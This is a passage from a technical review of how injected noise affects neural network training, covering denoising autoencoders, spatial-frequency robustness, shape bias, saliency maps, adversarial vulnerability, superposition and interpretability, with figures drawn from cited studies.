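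Adding equal noise to every direction never changes the order of the directions, because λ²/(λ + σ²) always rises with λ. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) use this in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* to prove that isotropic Gaussian noise does not help a linear autoencoder learn features for classification. The autoencoder represents the same directions at every noise level, and a linear classifier trained on its hidden layer can undo the shrinking that the noise causes.

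This is a drawback because the directions with the most variance are often not the most useful for recognising objects. Balestriero and LeCun trained a small convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Test accuracy was 45% when they kept only the directions with the most variance, which accounted for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only those with the least, which accounted for about 20%.

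### Gaussian noise, masking and salt-and-pepper noise

Masking sets a random share of the inputs to zero. Its effect on a linear denoiser depends on whether neighbouring pixels disappear together. For example, two neighbouring pixels might each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Their shared brightness, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, then has variance 1.9, and their contrast, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, has variance 0.1. Masking removes each pixel with probability 0.5 and doubles the ones that remain.

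- If each pixel has its own mask, the masking adds noise of variance 1 to both directions. The factors are 0.66 for brightness and 0.09 for contrast, the same as with Gaussian noise.
- If one mask covers both pixels, the noise variances are 1.9 and 0.1, and both factors are 0.5.

Masking whole patches therefore takes away coarse and fine information in equal proportion, while masking single pixels mainly suppresses the fine information.

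Balestriero and LeCun calculated how well the features of a linear autoencoder support classification when it is trained with masks of different sizes. On CIFAR-100, masking improved the features, especially when the hidden layer was small. On a dataset of Arabic digits with plain backgrounds, reconstruction and classification already needed similar features, and every mask larger than a single pixel made the features worse. The best mask size differed between datasets and is hard to choose without knowing the later task.

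Their proof about Gaussian noise does not extend to nonlinear networks. In *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) trained autoencoders with sigmoid neurons on whitened patches of 12 by 12 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. Whitening makes the variance roughly equal in every direction, so under the linear formula isotropic noise would favor no direction over another. Gaussian noise still produced Gabor-like filters, so the network must have picked up some other property of the images, such as the heavy-tailed filter responses discussed earlier. Weight decay, a ridge penalty on the weights, did not produce such filters at any of the ten strengths tested.

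| Noise | Effect on the patch | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Adds a random number to every pixel | Small, oriented edge detectors |
| Salt-and-pepper, 10% | Sets random pixels to the lowest or highest value | Edge detectors, slightly less localised |
| Masking, 55% | Sets random pixels to zero | A mixture of edge detectors and gratings, which are stripes across the patch |

This comparison relies on the look of the filters, and the examples differ in the strength of the noise as well as its type.

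Masking erases a pixel's value, so the network has to infer it from other pixels. Vincent and colleagues give the example of inputs that come in identical pairs. If training masks one input at a time, the network can fill it in by copying its twin and learn nothing else about the data. With a larger share masked, the twin is often missing too, and the network has to use wider patterns.

Their experiments on handwritten digits fit this account. Without masking, most filters looked random and a few detected small blobs of ink. As the masked share rose to 50%, more filters detected strokes and larger parts of digits, such as loops. Starting from the same random weights, some neurons became blob detectors when trained with low noise but stroke detectors when trained with high noise, in about the same position and orientation.

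### Spatial frequencies in photographs

An image is a sum of waves with different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry fine edges and grain. Natural photographs have most of their variance at low frequencies, while Gaussian pixel noise is equally strong at all frequencies. The filter calculation therefore predicts that networks trained with this noise will mostly ignore high frequencies.

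In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a Wide ResNet on noisy images from CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on noisy images from ImageNet. They drew a new noise level at random for each batch, up to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They then added one wave at a time to the test images and measured the error at each frequency.

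The networks trained without noise were sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise made networks much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. When the test noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the CIFAR-10 network trained without noise made less than half as many errors as the one trained with noise.

The high frequencies that noise suppresses can be useful. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images with the low frequencies removed. The remaining detail was almost invisible to people, but the classifiers' accuracy was above 50%.

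They also trained a CIFAR-10 network with a fixed filter that removed high frequencies from its input. Its accuracy rose from 67.7% to 74.5% on images with shot noise, the grain of photographs taken in low light, and fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on images with artificial fog. Noise training changed accuracy in the same directions, which supports the explanation based on frequency.

Variance at each frequency is only part of the explanation, however. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves but less accurate on real fog. In the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder for a network to ignore because they carry so much of the image. The random noise also did not reproduce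 how the waves that make up fog line up with one another, because matching their strength does not match their alignment.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes a training method that scrambles the phases, or positions, of waves outside a chosen frequency band in 30% or 50% of the training images. This makes those frequencies less informative without adding pixel noise, so it can help separate the effects of frequency from other effects of noise.

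### Texture and shape

Many textures consist of fine detail, so noise might make a network rely more on shape. Geirhos and colleagues introduced the usual test, which combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is

(answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape or the texture)

People average 96% on this measure, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 20%.

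In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with several changes to the images. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change to training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
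| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Noise added 5.4 percentage points to shape bias, and less aggressive cropping added more than twice as much. Hermann and colleagues also report a shape bias of 30.7% with noise alone, but that result is less certain. The shape and texture figures for noise alone are identical to those for colour distortion with blur, so one set may be a copying error.

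Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, found a larger effect with much stronger noise. They multiplied each training image by a random number α and added Gaussian noise of variance 1 − α², as in the training of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. At the median noise level, the standard deviation of the noise equaled the scaled image's full range from black to white. Shape bias rose to 57%, compared with 21% for a standard ResNet-50.

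Shape bias rose further, to 78%, when the test images had the same noise. This second increase is weak evidence of what the network learned, because noise on the test images hides their texture. Training time may explain part of the first increase, since the network trained with noise had 300 epochs and the standard one had 90. Hermann and colleagues found that tripling the training time raised shape bias by 7 points.

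Factors other than noise can also produce a high shape bias. Jaini and colleagues used image generators as classifiers by choosing the label that best accounted for each image. The diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion had shape biases of 99% and 93%, and Parti, which generates images piece by piece without diffusion noise, had a shape bias of 92%. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) trained networks both to classify images and to model how likely an image is. Their shape bias rose steadily to almost 70% as the weight on the second task increased.

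#### What the shape score measures

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise when a network gets worse at recognising texture and no better at recognising shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. In the table above, noise lowered texture answers from 38.8% to 35.5%. If shape answers had stayed at 17.2%, shape bias would still have risen from 30.7% to 32.6%. About a third of the rise in shape bias therefore comes from fewer texture answers, and the rest from more shape answers.

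*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found a similar problem with the test images. Removing texture from their backgrounds raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did.

The images are also hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet networks choose among all their labels, the networks named the correct shape in only 4% of cases and the correct texture in 21%. On a new set of images that show shape and texture separately, they named the correct shape in 46% of cases and the correct texture in 63%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still uses the older test, in a version made from Tiny ImageNet, and reports that standard networks prefer texture.

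Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that preference. They removed one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

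These results suggest another explanation for the noise experiments. Gaussian noise obscures small edges as well as texture, so it may make networks rely less on small parts of objects, which the shape score would count as a move away from texture. Applying Burgert and colleagues' method to networks trained with and without noise would help settle this. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy with the finer grid, but that recipe changed many things at once.

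The harm from losing fine detail also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did, and that medical networks relied more on colour.

### Clean images, familiar noise and unfamiliar damage

Whether training noise improves generalisation depends on the test images, which can be new images from the same source, images with the kind of noise used in training, or images damaged in some other way. The table gives the accuracy of the networks that Yin and colleagues trained with and without Gaussian noise, averaged over several severities of each kind of damage.

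| Test images | CIFAR-10, no training noise | CIFAR-10, training noise | ImageNet, no training noise | ImageNet, training noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 42.9% | 68.2% |
| Blur from frosted glass | 56.8% | 80.5% | 41.9% | 52.2% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 44.5% | 35.8% |

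Training with noise helped most on shot noise, which resembles the training noise. It also helped on blur and compression, which mainly alter high frequencies. Accuracy fell slightly on clean images and sharply on fog and reduced contrast, which mainly alter low frequencies.

Neurons with high thresholds could add to the loss on low-contrast images. In the earlier example, a threshold of 3 removed most of the noise from a filter whose response to its feature was 10. If the contrast falls to a quarter, the response falls to 2.5, and the same threshold removes the feature too. This is a conjecture, since Yin and colleagues did not measure thresholds.

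An average over all kinds of damage can hide these losses. On CIFAR-10, training with noise raised average accuracy on damaged images from 77% to 83%. But a standard benchmark score, which measures the error on each kind of damage relative to the ordinary network's, improved only from 100 to 98. The error on fog almost tripled, from 10% to 28%, and increases like this nearly cancelled the gains on other kinds of damage.

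A higher shape bias did not make the networks more robust. Jaini and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on 17 sets of unusual or damaged images. The standard network averaged 56% accuracy, and the one trained with diffusion noise averaged 57%. Adding noise to the test images gave the highest shape bias but lowered average accuracy to 43%.

The small loss of accuracy on clean photographs does not occur on every dataset. Poole and colleagues almost halved the test errors of their digit classifiers by adding Gaussian noise to the activations. Vincent and colleagues used noise only to pretrain each hidden layer, then trained the whole network on clean inputs. On rotated digits with photographs in the background, pretraining with 25% masking gave a test error of 43.8%, compared with 51.9% for the same pretraining without noise. On ordinary MNIST the errors were 1.28% and 1.40%, a difference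 within the margin of error. These networks had at most 50,000 training images, so they had more to gain from regularisation, and the final training on clean inputs could recover some of the detail that noise had suppressed.

Other ways of altering training images can avoid some of the losses. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which applies varied image transformations, after removing those that change brightness or contrast. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy to 96.9% on clean images, 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on reduced contrast. On shot noise, accuracy was 78.3%, a smaller improvement than training with Gaussian noise gave.

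*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) added Gaussian noise only inside a random patch of each image. A ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet was as robust to image damage overall as one trained on a mixture of stylised and ordinary images, and it was more accurate on clean images (75.6% compared with 74.6%). Networks trained with patch noise also kept filters that respond to high frequencies, probably because the rest of each image still contained usable fine detail.

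## Input gradients of networks trained with noise

A saliency map displays the input gradient of a class score as an image. Brightness usually shows the absolute size of each derivative, so the score is most sensitive to the brightest pixels. For a linear score w·x, the map shows the weights w and is the same for every image, but in a nonlinear network it depends on the image.

Input-gradient maps of ordinary image classifiers tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest in *SmoothGrad* that this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the input. They moved gradually from a photograph to a noisy copy that looked identical (σ = 0.01) and recorded the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives changed greatly.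 In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron crosses its threshold, and ordinary training does nothing to keep those jumps small.

Ordinary training also leaves part of the gradient undetermined. If two pixels always have the same value, like the identical inputs in the ridge regression example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) give the same output on every image in the data, but the second pair produces a much brighter gradient map. That map is accurate, since the network would respond strongly if the two pixels differed. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still considers it uncertain whether speckle reflects features the network has learned or the limits of the method.

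### Noise after training and noise during training

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose, averages the maps of n noisy copies of an image:

M(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇S(x + εᵢ)

SmoothGrad averages the gradient of the class score S over noisy copies of the input, without changing the network's weights. The SmoothGrad paper recommends about 50 copies and noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values. With enough copies, the resulting map describes a smoothed version of the network. For S = ReLU(x), the ordinary gradient is 0 at x = −0.1 and 1 at x = 0.1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad gives 0.16 and 0.84 at these points.

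*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) argues that SmoothGrad adds a series of higher-order derivatives to the gradient rather than smoothing it. For a smooth function, these are two descriptions of the same average. For a ReLU network, the series is misleading because the higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere. In the example, the series would leave the gradients at 0 and 1.

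Smilkov and colleagues trained a digit classifier and Inception, a convolutional network for photographs, on noisy inputs. The noise made the networks' input-gradient maps look cleaner, and applying SmoothGrad after training made them look cleaner still. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knows what a correct map should look like.

A cleaner gradient map from a noise-trained network does not explain the decisions of a network trained without noise. Yin and colleagues found that noise training makes classifiers less sensitive to fine detail, so some of the speckle may disappear because the noise-trained network relies on different cues.

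### How training noise shapes the gradient

The penalty on the squared Jacobian is one mechanism that can leave the input gradient mostly along the directions in which the data vary, even though the penalty treats all directions alike. In the two-pixel example, the weights (3, −2) are the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which responds to the pixels' shared value, and (2.5, −2.5), which responds only to a difference between them. The penalty shrinks both parts. Shrinking the first makes the predictions worse, which limits how far the penalty shrinks it, but shrinking the second doesn't affect predictions on clean images because the two pixels are always equal there.

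The other mechanism comes from learning to remove noise. Let x be a clean image, x̃ = x + ε a noisy one, and p(x̃) the density of noisy images. This density is an average of Gaussians of variance σ², one centred on each possible clean image. Differentiating each Gaussian with respect to x̃ multiplies it by (x − x̃)/σ². Averaging the results and dividing by p(x̃) gives

∇log p(x̃) = (average of x given x̃ − x̃)/σ²

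The denoiser with the lowest squared error outputs the average of x given x̃. Calling this output D(x̃) and rearranging,

D(x̃) = x̃ + σ²∇log p(x̃)

A good denoiser therefore moves its input toward more likely noisy images. If the data are Gaussian with mean zero and variance λ, the gradient of the log density is −x̃/(λ + σ²), and the formula gives D(x̃) = λx̃/(λ + σ²). This is the linear denoiser from the discussion of noise as a filter.

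In a denoiser, this direction appears in the output. In a classifier, it appears in the input gradient. A classifier trained on noisy images with cross-entropy does best when it outputs the true probability qᵢ of each class given x̃. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use Bayes' rule to write the gradient of such an ideal classifier as

∇log qᵢ = ∇log p(x̃ given class i) − Σⱼ qⱼ ∇log p(x̃ given class j)

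Applying the denoiser formula within each class makes x̃ cancel:

∇log qᵢ = (Dᵢ(x̃) − Σⱼ qⱼDⱼ(x̃))/σ²

Dᵢ(x̃) is the best estimate of the clean image given the noisy image x̃ and class i. With two classes and a 70% probability of "cat", the gradient for "cat" is 0.3(D_cat − D_dog)/σ². Background shared by both estimates cancels, so the gradient shows how the clean image would probably differ if it were a cat rather than a dog.

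This result applies to a perfect classifier and does not show that training produces one. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) splits the effect of Gaussian noise on cross-entropy training into ordinary learning and a term that compares the classifier's gradient with the density gradient. It presents this as evidence that robust training teaches a network about the distribution of images. But the term favours a classifier gradient that points opposite to ∇log p(x given the class), so it cannot by itself explain why the gradient would point towards likely images.

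### Do the gradients look meaningful?

Researchers call a network's gradients perceptually aligned if they look meaningful to people. One test is to change an image step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. With an ordinary network the image becomes grainy, but with some networks it starts to look like an example of the class.

Earlier work had found this resemblance after adversarial training, which searches at each step for the small input change that raises the loss most and trains on the changed input. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) asked in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* whether random noise has the same effect. They changed images over 300 steps using the gradients of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, averaging the gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The total change to an image could have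 a length of up to 40, or about 0.1 per pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) in a standard 224-by-224 colour image.

At σ = 0.5, the changed images resembled the chosen class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. At σ = 0.25, the process scattered parts of the object over the image, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce one coherent object. The images that Kaur and colleagues generated from random starting points often lacked overall coherence. For example, several solar dishes overlapped.

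They compared the images only by eye, and they combined noise in training with averaging the gradients afterwards. Using one noisy copy per step instead of 20 made the images only slightly worse, but 300 steps with fresh noise still average over many draws. Averaging the gradients of an ordinary network would have been a useful control to separate the effects of training noise and averaging.

#### Sensitivity on and off the data

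Srinivas and colleagues varied the training noise and measured the result. Their explanation starts from the idea that natural images lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At any image, the gradient has a part along this surface and a part perpendicular to it. They proved that, for very weak noise,

(squared size of the perpendicular part)/(squared size of the whole gradient) = (output change from perpendicular noise)/(output change from all noise)

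where the output changes are averages of squares. For the weights (3, −2), the ratio is 12.5/13, or 96%. For (0.5, 0.5) it is zero. A network that ignores perpendicular noise must therefore have gradients that lie along the surface.

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, with a penalty on the squared gradient, and with adversarial training. They used an autoencoder to estimate 128 of the 3,072 directions at each image as lying along the surface. They scored the maps by comparing them with the density gradient from a diffusion model, calculated as (D(x) − x)/σ² with σ = 0.5. Their similarity measure, LPIPS, compares how a separate image classifier responds to two pictures and matches human judgements well.

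All three methods produced the same pattern. With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to noise perpendicular to the surface than to noise along it. Stronger regularisation first reduced the perpendicular sensitivity and left sensitivity along the surface almost unchanged, while the maps became more similar to the density gradient. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the surface also fell, accuracy dropped steeply and the maps became less similar to the density gradient. The gradients were therefore most meaningful with an intermediate amount of noise.

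This is stronger evidence than a visual comparison, and it agrees with the two-pixel example. But it tests resemblance to a density gradient, which contains the whole image, while an ideal classifier's gradient contains only the differences between classes. The experiments on larger images used only adversarial training, so they do not extend the random-noise result beyond CIFAR-10.

#### Adversarial training gives sparser maps

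Random noise and adversarial training penalise the gradient g in different ways. If an attack can change every pixel by at most ε, its strongest first-order effect is to move each pixel by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. This changes the score by

ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

which is an L1 penalty, like the one in the Lasso. Gaussian noise penalises σ² Σᵢ gᵢ² instead, which spreads the gradient over pixels that carry the same information.

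*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the L1 result for a close variant of adversarial training, in two-layer ReLU networks as the width and the amount of data grow. In the paper's experiments, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet had sparser gradients when trained against stronger attacks. When the limit was on the total length of the change rather than the change to each pixel, adversarial training did not increase the gradients' Hoyer sparsity, a measure based on the ratio of Σᵢ |gᵢ| to the length of g. Lunk and colleagues did not test random noise, but the squared penalty from random noise gives no reason to expect sparse maps either.

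### Does a clearer map explain more?

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate plain gradient maps for images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The maps came from ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with a filter that blurs the activations of an early layer. The table gives ratings averaged over both datasets, and the other measurements for CIFAR-10.

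| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient information" rating, out of 5 | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating, out of 5 | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Change in map relative to change in output (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The faithfulness score measures how much removing a map's highest-ranked pixels harms the predictions. Adversarial training raised it slightly on CIFAR-10, lowered it slightly on Fashion-MNIST, and left it unchanged on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The students also rated whether they trusted the model's classification because of the map. These ratings rose by half with adversarial training, although it made the networks about ten percentage points less accurate on clean images from both datasets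 in the study. The clearer maps therefore made the students trust less accurate networks more.

A map can even look like the object for reasons unrelated to the prediction. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of an ordinary classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function u(x) to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but adds ∇u(x) to every logit's map. If u is a large multiple of the log density of images, all the maps point towards likely images, whatever the classifier uses to tell the classes apart. Taking the gradient of log qᵢ instead of a logit avoids this problem, because u cancels.

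Robust networks do not necessarily categorize images as people do. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories. Four robust classifiers predicted people's answers better than chance, but less well than other participants' majority answer did. Another 17 robust models that were not used to generate the images did no better. The images were deliberately difficult, so the result does not measure how often people and robust classifiers disagree about ordinary photographs.

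### Gradient masking

Many attacks follow the input gradient to find an adversarial example. Gradient masking occurs when the local gradient does not lead to an adversarial example that exists nearby. For example, suppose a network makes an error when ReLU(x − 0.1) exceeds 0.05. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow, but raising x to 0.2 causes the error.

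Bricken and colleagues say that both noise and sparsity can cause masking, so they do not claim that their noise-trained networks resist adversarial attacks. They cite an earlier defence based on Top-k activations that seemed robust until other attacks defeated it.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found gradient masking in a network whose gradients looked meaningful. The defence adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. A standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 left it with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues then averaged gradients over the defence's randomness, took more steps, and designed the attacks on a copy that averaged the layers' predictions. The best attacks reduced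 accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

Some of this masking came from randomness at test time, which is absent when a network is trained with noise but run without it. Neurons that noise has pushed far below their thresholds could still mask a weakness, as in the ReLU example.

Randomised smoothing, the method behind Kaur and colleagues' networks, offers a guarantee that does not depend on failed attacks. It averages the predicted probabilities over noisy copies of the input. If the two highest averages are q₁ and q₂, no change shorter than

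(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can alter the predicted class, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard Gaussian. With σ = 0.5, q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. In practice the averages are estimates, so the guarantee holds with high probability. It applies to the averaged classifier and not to a single pass through the noise-trained network.

### Adversarial examples and superposition

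Superposition offers a reason why a speckled map might be accurate. Suppose a layer represents features with activations aᵢ along directions vᵢ of length 1. Reading out feature j gives

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (vⱼ·vᵢ)aᵢ

The sum is interference from the other features. The input gradient of this readout contains the same sum with ∇aᵢ in place of aᵢ, so the gradient map for one feature includes faint traces of the patterns that activate the others. An attacker can use these traces, even though they may look like noise. If 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, changing each of their activations by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the readout by 0.5.

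Elhage and colleagues found that their toy autoencoders became more vulnerable to attack as they represented more features per dimension. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link in both directions, using toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 hidden neurons. Making the features sparser increased superposition and generally increased vulnerability, though vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and networks trained without it had about twice as much interference on average.

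Gorton and Lewis also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 networks. At a given sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But adversarial training could instead leave activations with fewer important dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if their features overlapped just as much.

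Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided this problem by studying the final layer of classifiers, where each class has a known direction. In a small linear network that represented six classes in two dimensions, the changes found by a standard attack had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with those predicted from the overlaps. When the layer had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

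In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions also predicted how attacks changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the strongest correlation comes from a network with a severely limited last layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but is not the only cause.

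Regularisation can add to this vulnerability. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in a transformer without a narrow layer, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight noise might have a similar effect, because it can also favour low rank, as it does in the linear networks of Orvieto and colleagues.

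Random input noise penalizes interference much less than an attack does. In the example with 100 overlapping features, suppose noise changes each activation by 0.05 in a random direction. Most of the changes cancel, so the readout typically shifts by 0.05, compared with 0.5 under attack. The average squared error rises by 0.0025 instead of 0.25. Adversarial training may therefore reduce superposition where Gaussian noise of similar strength per feature hardly affects it.

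## The argument that noise can make networks more transparent

Bricken and colleagues suggested that noise could make networks easier to interpret because it produces sparse, specialised neurons. A full argument for this needs four premises:

1. Training with noise makes activations sparser, or lines features up with neurons.
2. The neurons of such a network have fewer meanings.
3. A network of such neurons has a clearer explanation, and ideally only one.
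4. The cost in performance is acceptable.

All four have to hold for the same network and the same noise, and no experiment has checked them together. For example, the small GPT-2 model became much sparser without losing accuracy, but nobody measured what its neurons responded to.

### Does noise make neurons sparse or aligned?

Several kinds of noise, including input noise in autoencoders and random labels in digit classifiers, make activations sparser in small networks. But the effect depends on the noise and on the rest of the training. In a linear layer, Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction doesn't encourage features to line up with individual neurons. Dropout encourages networks to keep copies of the same feature in several neurons, and noise that made some networks sparse left others with dead neurons.

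Specialised neurons can also appear without injected noise. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with one hidden layer on inputs from 25 clusters. One coordinate of each input marked its cluster, and the target depended on one other coordinate, different for each cluster. They counted a neuron as specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely along the two coordinates that mattered for a single cluster. About 16% of active ReLU neurons and 78% of active GELU neurons were specialised, compared with almost none when the weights had random directions. Training still involved some noise from minibatches and slightly noisy targets.

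### Neurons that fire rarely and mean two things

Suppose features A and B each have the value 1 on a random 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and a neuron computes

h = ReLU(A + B − 0.5)

The neuron fires on only 1.99% of inputs, but it responds to two features, so an activation of 0.5 could come from either. Giving each feature its own neuron would not make the layer sparser, because the two neurons together would fire 0.02 times per input on average, compared with 0.0199 for the shared neuron.

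Strong input noise can make biases more negative, which raises the threshold for firing. This stops a neuron from responding to a second feature only if its response to that feature is weaker. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for feature A and 0.6 for feature B. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves a neuron that fires for A but not for B alone. If both weights are 1, the neuron fires for either feature at any threshold below 1, and only when both are present at a threshold between 1 and 2.

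Researchers often assume that sparse units have fewer meanings. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford text on sparse autoencoders, explains that people look for representations with few active dimensions "because we think these will be more interpretable". Some evidence supports this assumption. Label noise made the neurons of digit classifiers sparser and more selective for single digits. Anthropic's softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function in which large activations suppress smaller ones, also made neurons easier to interpret. According to the forum summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. But the summary adds that SoLU may have hidden other features and made them even harder to interpret. Noise could have the same side effect, and counting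 the neurons people can interpret would not reveal it.

Abedsoltan and colleagues measured specialisation and monosemanticity separately. Their monosemanticity score is the share of a neuron's squared activation that comes from its own cluster. ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons multiply two linear functions of the input, one of which first passes through a ReLU (in ReGLU) or a smooth variant of it (in SwiGLU).

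| Activation function | Specialised neurons, as a share of active ones | Specialised neurons with a score above ½ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 65.7% |
| GELU | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 71.8% |

GELU networks had the largest share of specialised neurons, but fewer than half of those neurons were monosemantic by this measure.

A specialised neuron can respond to other clusters because the coordinate that predicts the target in one cluster also varies in all the others. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2m + t − 2), where m is 1 in its own cluster and 0 elsewhere, and t is a standard Gaussian in every cluster. Such a neuron fires on half the inputs from its own cluster and on 2.3% of those from each of the other 24. In total it fires on 4.2% of inputs, slightly more than half of which come from other clusters. But it responds to them weakly, so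 its own cluster accounts for 78% of its squared activation. Whether the neuron has one meaning therefore depends on how much weight we give its weak activations.

### Does noise leave fewer explanations?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. A typical network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and learned a logic gate such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

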